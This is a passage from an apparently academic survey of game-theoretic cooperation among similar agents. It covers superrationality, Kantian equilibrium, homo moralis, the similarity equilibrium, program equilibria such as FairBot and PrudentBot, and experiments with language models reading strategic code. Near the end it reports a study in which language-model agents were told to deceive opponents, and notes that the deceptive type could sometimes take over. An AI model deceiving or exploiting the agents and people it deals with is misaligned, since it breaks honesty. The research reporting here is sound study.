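3. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each cooperates.

He called players who reason this way superrational. In a symmetric game, where all players face the same options and payoffs, superrational players choose the strategy s that maximises u(s, s, …, s), the payoff to each player when everyone uses s.

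When similar agents will all use the same strategy, the best one may be to choose at random. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims. If they all make the same choice without randomising, either everyone claims or no one does, and nobody wins. The best common strategy is to claim with probability 1/20, which gives each person a chance of just under 2% of getting the money.

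Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, had felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate, and calculated that he would then earn roughly three times as much by defecting. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had ignored the others' ability to make the same calculation, but agreed that anyone who considers their decision independent of the others' should defect. Some of the cooperators also had other motives, and one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector. We can therefore learn little about ideal reasoners from the experiment, but it shows how hard the first premise is to satisfy, even among people chosen for their intelligence.

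### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed Kantian equilibrium in 2010. His players care only about their own payoffs, but each asks whether it would be better if everyone changed their action in the same proportion. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, define it for actions q₁, …, qₙ that are positive numbers. The actions form an equilibrium if, for every player i,

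uᵢ(λq₁, …, λqₙ) is highest at λ = 1

where λ is the factor that multiplies everyone's action.

In the reference game, an action can be a probability of cooperating, p for one player and q for the other. If both probabilities are multiplied by λ, the first player's payoff is 1 + λ(3q − p). When both players cooperate half the time, this is 1 + λ, which increases with λ, so both would like everyone to cooperate more. Once both cooperate for certain, the probabilities can't go any higher and neither player wants to lower them, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

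The condition also holds whenever one player cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with a probability of at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the player who always cooperates gets 1 and the other gets about 3.67. Scaling both actions preserves the ratio between them, so the exploited player cannot use this test to object to the ratio. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) points out that the equilibrium depends on both the status quo and the rule for changing actions. All these outcomes are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) lists efficiency as one of the concept's attractions.

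### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, changed the agent's preferences instead. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from playing x against y. Homo moralis maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where κ, its degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is its own payoff, and the second is what it would get if the other player used its strategy too. At κ = 0 it is simply selfish. At κ = 1 it is "homo kantiensis", which does whatever would be best for itself if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull derive the name from Kant's instruction to act only on maxims that one could will to be universal laws.

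Suppose such an agent cooperates with probability p in the reference game while the other player cooperates with probability q. Its utility is

(1 − κ) × (1 + 3q − p) + κ × (1 + 2p)

which rises with p at the rate 3κ − 1. It therefore cooperates when κ is above 1/3, defects when κ is below 1/3, and is indifferent at exactly 1/3.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues introduced the similarity equilibrium in August 2026, mainly to describe how language models respond to information about their similarity to other players. It applies to symmetric games in which all players start with the same strategy s. When one player considers switching to s′, each other player independently follows with probability b and otherwise stays with s. In a two-player game, s is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

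u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s)

where bs′ + (1 − b)s means playing s′ with probability b and s otherwise. (The full definition allows any number of players and a different b for each pair.)

If b = 0, the others never follow, so the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s), which defines a symmetric Nash equilibrium. If b = 1, they always follow, so the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′), and s must be the best common strategy, which is the one superrational players would choose.

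Between these extremes, Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose. With n players and the same b throughout, each gets at least

(payoff from the best common strategy) − R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the gap between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. To see why, suppose a player considers switching to the best common strategy. All the others follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and then she gets the best common payoff. Otherwise she falls short of it by at most R. In equilibrium she must already be doing at least as well as this switch would do on average. Adding up the players' bounds gives a bound on total welfare.

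In the reference game, the best common payoff is 3 and R is 4, so at b = 0.9 each player is sure of at least 2.6. The actual result is better. If both players cooperate with probability x and one considers changing to y, her expected payoff is

1 + 3(1 − b)x + (3b − 1)y

This rises with y when b is greater than 1/3, so mutual cooperation is then the only similarity equilibrium. When b is less than 1/3, mutual defection is the only one. When b is exactly 1/3, every common strategy is a similarity equilibrium.

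Similarity can also solve the equilibrium selection problem. In the stag hunt described earlier, two hare hunters get 3 each. A hare hunter expects 4b from switching to stag, so hunting hare stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 3/4. Hunting stag remains an equilibrium at every b.

Larger groups need much more similarity to cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, anyone who doesn't push gets nothing. When everyone plans to push, a player expects $1,000 × b¹⁹ from holding back, which exceeds $100 only if b is above about 0.89. With two players, b would need to exceed only 0.1. Hofstadter called this weakness "reverberant doubt". A player who wavers slightly must suppose that the other nineteen are wavering too, which gives her more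 reason to push.

For intermediate values of b, an equilibrium may not exist. Kundu and colleagues give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 2, a loss costs 2 and a tie pays 1. If both players always choose rock, either can gain by switching to paper, because the other will sometimes stay with rock and lose. If both randomise evenly, either can gain by always choosing rock, because the other will sometimes do the same and they will tie. No strategy shared by both players is stable in this game for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

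### Why one third keeps appearing

An EDT agent cooperates in the reference game when the other player's chance of making the same choice, p, exceeds 2/3. This is the same condition as b or κ exceeding 1/3. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so if w is the weight a player puts on the other's cooperation accompanying her own, cooperating is worth 3w − 1 more than defecting. The theories differ only in what w represents:

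| Theory | The weight w |
|---|---|
| EDT | How much more likely the other player is to cooperate if one cooperates oneself: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 |
| Similarity equilibrium | The probability b that the other follows a change |
| Homo moralis | The moral weight κ |

Setting 2p − 1 equal to 1/3 gives p = 2/3. The same relation holds if the other player copies one's choice with probability b and otherwise tosses a coin. The two choices then match with probability b + (1 − b)/2, which is 2/3 when b is 1/3. The earlier one-third threshold for an altruist comes from the same costs and benefits.

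Expected payoffs in a two-player game are averages over what the other player does, so π(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) equals (1 − b) × π(s′, s) + b × π(s′, s′). This is the utility of homo moralis with κ = b. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) uses a many-player version of this utility, in which each other player hypothetically switches to one's own strategy with probability κ. This version also matches the formula of Kundu and colleagues.

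The match with EDT depends on additive payoffs, and the payoffs in the game Hofstadter set his friends are not additive. Alger and Weibull analyse the same game with 2 added to every payoff. Two homo moralis players defect if κ is at most 1/4 and cooperate if it is at least 2/3. They mix between those values, and at κ = 1/2 each cooperates with probability 2/3. An EDT agent that expects the other player to make the same choice with probability p, whatever the agent itself chooses, instead switches from defection to cooperation at p = 5/7, where w is 3/7.

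### Where the theories disagree

Suppose one player is a program that always defects, and the other player knows this. In the reference game, homo moralis with κ = 1/2 still cooperates, because 3κ − 1 is positive whatever the other player does. It gets 0, when defecting would have given it 1. Fosgerau and Weibull stress that κ is "a preference parameter, not a belief", so learning about the opponent doesn't change it. A player who cooperates because she believes in similarity would defect here, since the program's move doesn't vary with hers and b is zero. She can't use Kantian equilibrium to choose her move, because it only classifies combinations of actions, and one-sided cooperation is not a Kantian equilibrium.

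An engineer who gives an agent a high κ therefore makes it exploitable. If the engineer instead makes the agent believe that other agents are similar to it, the engineer has to make sure that this belief is accurate.

The best common strategy can also be a poor way to divide work. Suppose two agents must each pick one of two tasks. If they pick different tasks, the one that does the first task gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they pick the same task, both get nothing. The best common strategy is to pick each task half the time, which gives each agent 0.75 on average. The symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the first task two thirds of the time, gives 0.67, so even perfect similarity adds little. Exact copies also need independent sources of randomness, since with the same random numbers they would always pick the same task. If an outside signal assigned them different tasks, they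 would average 1.5.

Alger and Weibull credit Ariel Rubinstein with an example based on these payoffs. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody picks the first task. If she is Homo kantiensis, she still picks each task half the time, so she averages 0.5 and her partner averages 1. A selfish or altruistic visitor would always pick the second task, getting 1 and giving her partner 2. The locals would therefore rather meet a selfish visitor than a perfectly moral one.

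The example also shows that homo moralis does not maximise expected utility over material outcomes. Homo kantiensis values each task alone at 0 but an even mixture of the two at 0.75. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either. Her preferences are over strategies, not just over the results they produce.

### When the players have different roles

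If only one of the haulage agents has news to share, the other can't do the same. One solution is to have each agent choose a plan for both roles, as if it didn't know which it would have. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) apply this to a seller who can gain G by selling a defective good that costs the buyer L. A homo moralis seller with no other social motives refuses to sell if κL exceeds G. Similarly, an agent that could save its own company 1 by withholding news worth 3 to the other company would share it when κ is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the two-sided game.

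In a laboratory experiment, people chose the selfish option less often when the instructions pointed out that they had an equal chance of being in the other role. The odds were the same in both versions of the instructions, so people may not consider the reversed roles unless prompted.

Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, shows that such reasoning can matter even when κ is tiny. Suppose an item costs its seller 2 and is worth 6 to the buyer. Each player sets an asking price in case she is the seller and a maximum price in case she is the buyer. Two selfish players can be in an equilibrium where both ask 7 and offer at most 1, because neither gains by changing alone. A slightly moral player would change both prices to 4. Her actual payoff would stay the same, but she would now trade with someone who used her own plan. For any κ strictly between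 0 and 1, only equilibria with trade in both roles remain.

Kantian equilibrium has a further difficulty, because players can measure the same action in different ways. Sloev and Lianos give the example of two countries that both benefit from reducing pollution but have different costs. "Doing the same" could mean that both change their physical reductions by the same proportion, or that both change their spending by the same proportion:

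| | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| Kantian, scaling reductions | 2.19 | 1.83 | 3.71 |
| Kantian, scaling spending | 2.03 | 2.03 | 3.70 |

Both countries do better under either version than in the Nash equilibrium, but Country 1, which has lower costs, prefers to scale reductions, while Country 2 prefers to scale spending. Itai Sher argued in 2020 that the theory therefore needs a morally privileged way of measuring actions. Roemer accepted that the result depends on how actions are measured, but replied that identifying the relevant symmetry is part of moral reasoning. According to *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026), he insisted that Kantianism presupposes symmetry. This is a reasonable defence of the moral idea, but unequal players still face a bargaining problem that Kantian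 equilibrium was supposed to avoid.

### Which degree of morality evolution favours

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would survive if agents with higher material payoffs became more common. The answer depends on how likely agents are to meet others of their own type, which the index of assortativity, σ, measures. Suppose a population consists of residents, who are all of one type, and a few mutants, who are all of another. Then σ is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, in the limit as mutants become rare. It is zero if everyone meets at random. For siblings who each inherit their values from one parent chosen at random, it is 1/2.

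If residents play x and a rare mutant plays y, the mutant's average payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

This is the utility of homo moralis with κ = σ. Residents with those preferences already play the strategy that would be best for a mutant, so a mutant that behaves differently does worse. Alger and Weibull prove that this type is evolutionarily stable against all types that would behave differently, provided it has a unique best reply to its own equilibrium strategy. A type with a single equilibrium strategy that differs from that of homo moralis is unstable if mutants can have any preferences.

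In the reference game, siblings would therefore evolve to cooperate, since 1/2 is above 1/3. Alger and Weibull also consider business students in classes of 100. A teacher occasionally changes the values of about 40 students in one class, and half of all graduates form partnerships with classmates. This makes σ about 0.2, which is too low for cooperation. If graduates can tell who was in their own class, the favoured κ is instead about 0.39 towards classmates, which is enough for cooperation, and zero towards everyone else.

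If one model dominated the market for AI agents, that alone would not raise σ, because when agents meet at random, a rare new type is as likely as any other type to meet the dominant model.

The theorem also assumes that:

- the population is large and agents meet in pairs,
- they can't choose or leave their partners,
- nobody can observe anyone else's preferences,
- each type plays an equilibrium strategy given how often it meets the other, and
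- both players are equally likely to have either role.

Gauthier's constrained maximisers, which recognise one another, violate the third assumption. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair the theorem. It also reports that the result fails if players can use mixed equilibria or coordinate on asymmetric ones. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The evolutionary case for caring about similar agents is therefore stronger than the case for caring about them in the way homo moralis does.

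### The charge of magical thinking

Critics compare these theories to magical thinking, the false belief that one's own action affects what the other player does. Hofstadter admitted that his argument sounds like "voodoo" to many people. He replied by imagining a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 will expect to find 39 in the envelopes, but she doesn't think their contents have changed.

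Superrational players therefore need not believe in any strange kind of causation. But a causal decision theorist can agree that all rational players will choose alike and conclude that they will all defect. To avoid that conclusion, Hofstadter has to compare a world where reason leads everyone to cooperate with one where it leads everyone to defect. At most one of these worlds is possible, so he faces the same difficulty with impossible suppositions that functional decision theory does.

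Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe concede that homo moralis preferences have a similar mathematical effect to magical thinking, but reply that these preferences require no false beliefs. Homo moralis can know that its opponent will defect and still prefer to do what would be best if both did it. The reply succeeds, but accepting it means giving up Hofstadter's claim that cooperating gets you the most money for yourself.

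Roemer's players don't need false beliefs either. They keep their selfish preferences, so each would gain 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation in the reference game. They still cooperate because they accept a norm about which changes to consider.

Kundu and colleagues leave open whether an ideal agent should reason as the similarity equilibrium assumes. They note that this requires some form of evidential reasoning, which causal theorists reject. Even by evidential standards, cooperation is justified only if the agent's estimate of b is roughly right. In the reference game, an agent that believes b is 0.5 expects to gain 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting. If b is really 0.1, cooperating yields 0.7 less than defecting, and the agent has made the mistake that critics of this reasoning describe.

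## Agents that can read or simulate one another

Computer programs can sometimes check how similar they are instead of guessing. For example, the two haulage companies could each publish their agent's source code for the other company's agent to read before deciding whether to share its news.

### Program games and CliqueBot

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the reference Prisoner's Dilemma, and changes what the players choose:

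1. Each player submits a computer program.
2. Each program receives the other program's source code as input.
3. Each program outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for that pair of actions.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Preston McAfee described such games in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

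All three found the same simple program, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

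The players don't need an unusual decision theory for this. CliqueBot reads the program it faces, so a player's choice of program causally affects what CliqueBot does. A player who follows CDT and expects to face CliqueBot will therefore submit CliqueBot too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would prevent cooperation. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". The haulage agents would fail the test because each contains its own company's instructions.

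Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem using programs that compare text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state that, under this theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by randomising independently and each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her down to. The programs play their agreed parts if they are facing the agreed programs, and otherwise punish whoever submitted something else.

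In the reference game, for example, one program might cooperate with certainty while its partner cooperates with probability 0.4. Their expected payoffs are then 1.2 and 3.6, respectively. Patient players can sustain the same payoffs by repeating the game, but these programs can achieve them in a single round.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program whose choice would depend on how the other program behaves. Their FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers. As long as the axioms imply nothing false, no program can exploit FairBot, since it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

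Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection also seems consistent. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system that includes Peano Arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then by Löb's theorem the system can prove the statement itself.

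Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. "Provable" here means provable in Peano Arithmetic.

1. If A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true, because that is how the programs work.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
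4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. Peano Arithmetic can prove line 4, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they are looking for, and can do so even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because a proof of defection has no effect on FairBot, which defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation.

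Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how the reasoning avoids an endless regress of proofs about proofs. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, here "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Suppose the sentence is verified. The agents can then verify that it has been verified, and this fact and the sentence together prove that they will cooperate. Finding that proof makes them cooperate. So if the sentence is verified, the agents cooperate, which means the sentence is true. This reasoning itself verifies the sentence, so the agents do cooperate.

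### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3 by doing so, when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this waste. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both tests. The second test is necessary because a program's behaviour towards PrudentBot alone doesn't show whether its cooperation is conditional. PrudentBot resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, but it relies on proofs instead of judgements of character.

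The second test also needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But an inconsistent set of axioms can prove anything, so PrudentBot can prove that FairBot finds no such proof only if it assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With Peano Arithmetic alone, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

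### Programs with a limited search

FairBot as described isn't a working program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and cooperates only if one shows that its opponent will cooperate. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. They also cooperate with other programs that cooperate whenever there is a short proof that their opponent will.

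Checking every possible proof up to length k takes time that grows exponentially with k. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If two FairBots both begin with the proof of their own cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second.

Most people find the result surprising. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what a FairBot with a large limit would do against itself. After discussing the question in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

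CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of FairBot. It defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. But two CUPODs with a large limit on proof length defect against each other, because the five-line argument also works with "defects" in place of "cooperates". With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects.

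Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, although one might expect each to wait for the other.

They could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved in November 2026 that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. In the reference game, that gives FairBot 4 and CUPOD nothing. Their argument, which they also checked by computer, runs as follows:

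1. FairBot is looking for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD is looking for a proof that FairBot defects.
2. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout would turn either proof into the other without changing its length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect, and FairBot would have proved something false.
4. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action.

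Some other match-ups remain unsolved. They depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows how long such a proof must be.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But two programs that simply run each other never finish. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed εGroundedFairBot, which avoids the problem by sometimes acting without looking:

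1. With probability ε, it cooperates immediately.
2. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain lasts more than n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain averages 1/ε runs, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs always cooperate.

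To check whether this is an equilibrium, let q be the probability that a rival program cooperates with εGroundedFairBot. The rival can't tell whether it is being simulated, so q is the same in both cases. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the player who submitted the rival expects

1 + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so the player does best with a program that is certain to cooperate, which earns 3. At exactly 2/3 every program earns 3, and above 2/3 defecting is better. Two εGroundedFairBots are therefore in equilibrium in the reference game when ε is at most 2/3. The other program's action follows one's own with probability 1 − ε, so this is the same one-third threshold as before. Here the dependence is causal, so the threshold applies to a CDT player too.

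Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows that εGroundedFairBot also cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates with PrudentBot too if PrudentBot's second test is changed to require only a high probability that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. Otherwise, εGroundedFairBot would fail the test because it has a small chance of cooperating with DefectBot. CliqueBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of them. These results suggest that the newer programs are robust, although Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition.

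The programs treat other opponents differently:

| Program | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| εGroundedFairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

### Three or more programs

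Simulation is harder with three players. If each program ran both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run would start 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the simulations could multiply forever.

Running one opponent chosen at random doesn't always work either. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate. Player 2 or Player 3 could get 11 by defecting alone, and the other two can make this unprofitable only by punishing the defector together. Suppose Player 1's program runs Player 2's program, which defects. Player 1 can't tell whether Player 2 is cheating or punishing Player 3 for having cheated in a further simulation, and so doesn't know whom to punish.

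Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one that is less than ε.
2. If the count is zero, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence with numbers removed from the front.
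4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and responds to that history.

Removing numbers lowers the count, so the simulations end, and the simulated history shows who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can support any payoffs possible in the game that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her down to. This result nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem but does not rely on identical code.

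If the programs have only private random numbers, the full result holds only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The example above and the reference game are both such games. In some other games, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria, and nobody has worked out exactly which ones they can reach.

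### An agent that may be a simulation

As in Neal's simulation version of Newcomb's problem, a program that others run may be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld raise the same issue for a trust game in which the partner moves only after receiving an investment. With the payoffs used earlier for investing, and 4 each if there is no investment, the game is:

| | Investor | Partner |
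|---|---|---|
| No investment | 4 | 4 |
| Investment, partner shares | 10 | 10 |
| Investment, partner keeps | 0 | 20 |

As in the simultaneous version, the partner does better by keeping the returns, so an investor who foresees this doesn't invest.

Now suppose the partner is a program that the investor can run. She runs it once, telling it that it has received the investment, and she invests if and only if the simulated partner shares. The program shares with probability p, using fresh random numbers each time. With the investor's rule fixed, the partner's expected payoff is

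(1 − p) × 4 + p × [10p + 20(1 − p)] = 4 + 16p − 10p²

The partner's expected payoff is highest at p = 0.8, where it equals 10.4. Always sharing would give the partner 10, and never sharing would give it 4. The investor gets 7.2 on average, which is better than not investing. But an investor who knew that p was 0.8 would expect 8 from investing, whatever the simulation did, so the result depends on her sticking to the rule of investing only when the simulation shares.

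The partner's designer can find the best policy this way. But the partner decides after learning that it has received the investment, and a CDT agent in that position needs to know the probability that it is the simulation.

Philosophers discuss such questions using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld's version features the AI system that takes over a car in an emergency and remembers nothing afterwards. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency each, while the other half are bad and cause two each. When the system wakes up, how likely is it that its driver is good? "Halfers" answer 1/2, since the system was certain to wake up at least once with either driver. "Thirders" answer 1/3, since they weight every awakening equally and bad drivers cause twice as many as good drivers.

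Suppose the partner in the trust game has thirder beliefs and a policy of sharing with probability p. The simulation always happens, and the real choice happens with probability p, so there are 1 + p occasions on average. The partner is therefore in the simulation with probability 1/(1 + p) and in the real game with probability p/(1 + p). It works out the effect of sharing on this occasion alone, and holds fixed what it would do on the other:

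- If it is in the simulation, sharing causes the investor to invest. The real partner then expects 20 − 10p instead of 4, a gain of 16 − 10p.
- If it is in the real game, sharing gives it 10 instead of 20, a loss of 10.

Weighting these by their probabilities, the expected gain from sharing is

[(16 − 10p) − 10p]/(1 + p) = (16 − 20p)/(1 + p)

When p is below 0.8, the gain is positive and the agent would rather share, while above 0.8 it would rather keep the money. The agent has no reason to depart from its policy only when p is exactly 0.8, so CDT with thirder beliefs leads to the policy the designer would have chosen. The calculation assumes that the simulated partner cares about what the real one receives.

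A halfer following CDT would settle on sharing with probability about 0.85, which is slightly too high. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, to a first approximation, thirders choose well if they follow CDT and halfers do if they follow EDT. An EDT agent already treats its choice as evidence of what it does on the other occasion, so thirder beliefs would make it count that occasion twice.

### From short programs to real agents

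FairBot and similar programs are only a few lines long, whereas a language model has billions of parameters. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. An agent can simulate an opponent whose program nobody understands, but it needs a working copy of the opponent and all the information the opponent will have when it chooses.

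A player must also know that the program she inspected is the one that will run. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can each make their program take any action without the other program detecting it. They prove that deterministic program equilibria then lead only to the outcomes of ordinary Nash equilibria, which in the reference game means mutual defection.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that in a program game the designers, not the agents, do the strategic reasoning. CliqueBot never calculates payoffs, so it would behave the same way if they changed. Conitzer and Oesterheld want a theory of how an agent could work out for itself that it should act like εGroundedFairBot. Learning doesn't reliably achieve this. Standard learning methods have led to mutual defection in experiments with both repeated games and program games.

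Readable code also leaves players with many equilibria to choose from. If two designers each write a program for the equilibrium that favours their own side, the programs might fail to cooperate at all. Duclaux and colleagues analysed a library of eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, in the reference game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They found three groups of equilibria, which give each player 3, 2.5 or 1 on the reference scale. When they simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, every population they tried ended up cooperating fully.

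They then gave each program only partial information about which program it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent led to universal defection, and removing 48% led to universal cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full information.

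The exact thresholds mean little for real agents because they depend on the choice of eight programs and on an unproved assumption about the outcomes of two match-ups. But the experiment shows that programs may not need to read all of each other's code to cooperate.

### Language models and readable code

Before language models, few programs could make good use of another program's code. In a 2013 tournament where entrants received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*).

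In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read strategic code. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Much stronger models now exist, but the test was much easier than FairBot's task, because the opponent was always the same simple program and never read any code.

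The researchers then had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, after seeing the other's program from the previous stage. The programs could also read each other's code while running. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

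The honest agents lost a moderate amount to the other two types, but all three types generally did best when paired with honest agents. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. The agents instead studied the code between stages and rewrote their own programs in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple strategies similar to tit for tat.

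Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial mixture. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Each program played ten rounds, and ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation, so the results are weak evidence that language models would find the cooperative equilibria of a one-shot program game.

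In Glass's August 2026 tournament, each strategy was a short document in ordinary language rather than code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read two documents at a time and decided whether the first strategy would split 60 units equally with the second or take them all. Utility rose more slowly than the number of units, so the recipient of a share gained about five times as much utility as the giver lost.

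Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. "Mirror", which shares with strategies that would share with it, won with a score of 59.1, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shared and 40.4 for one that always took everything. For each of these two unconditional strategies, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

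When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent, just as cooperation and defection seem to be for two FairBots. Löb's theorem doesn't apply here, so the outcome depended on the judge, which chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge's disposition rather than to the strategy. Decisions by two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched the first judge's in 97.5% and 96.3% of the 81 cases, so the outcome was not specific to one model.

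The models in this tournament were judges, not players. They also carried out every strategy as written, so no player could publish a cooperative document and then act differently.

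## Moral dilemmas as decision problems

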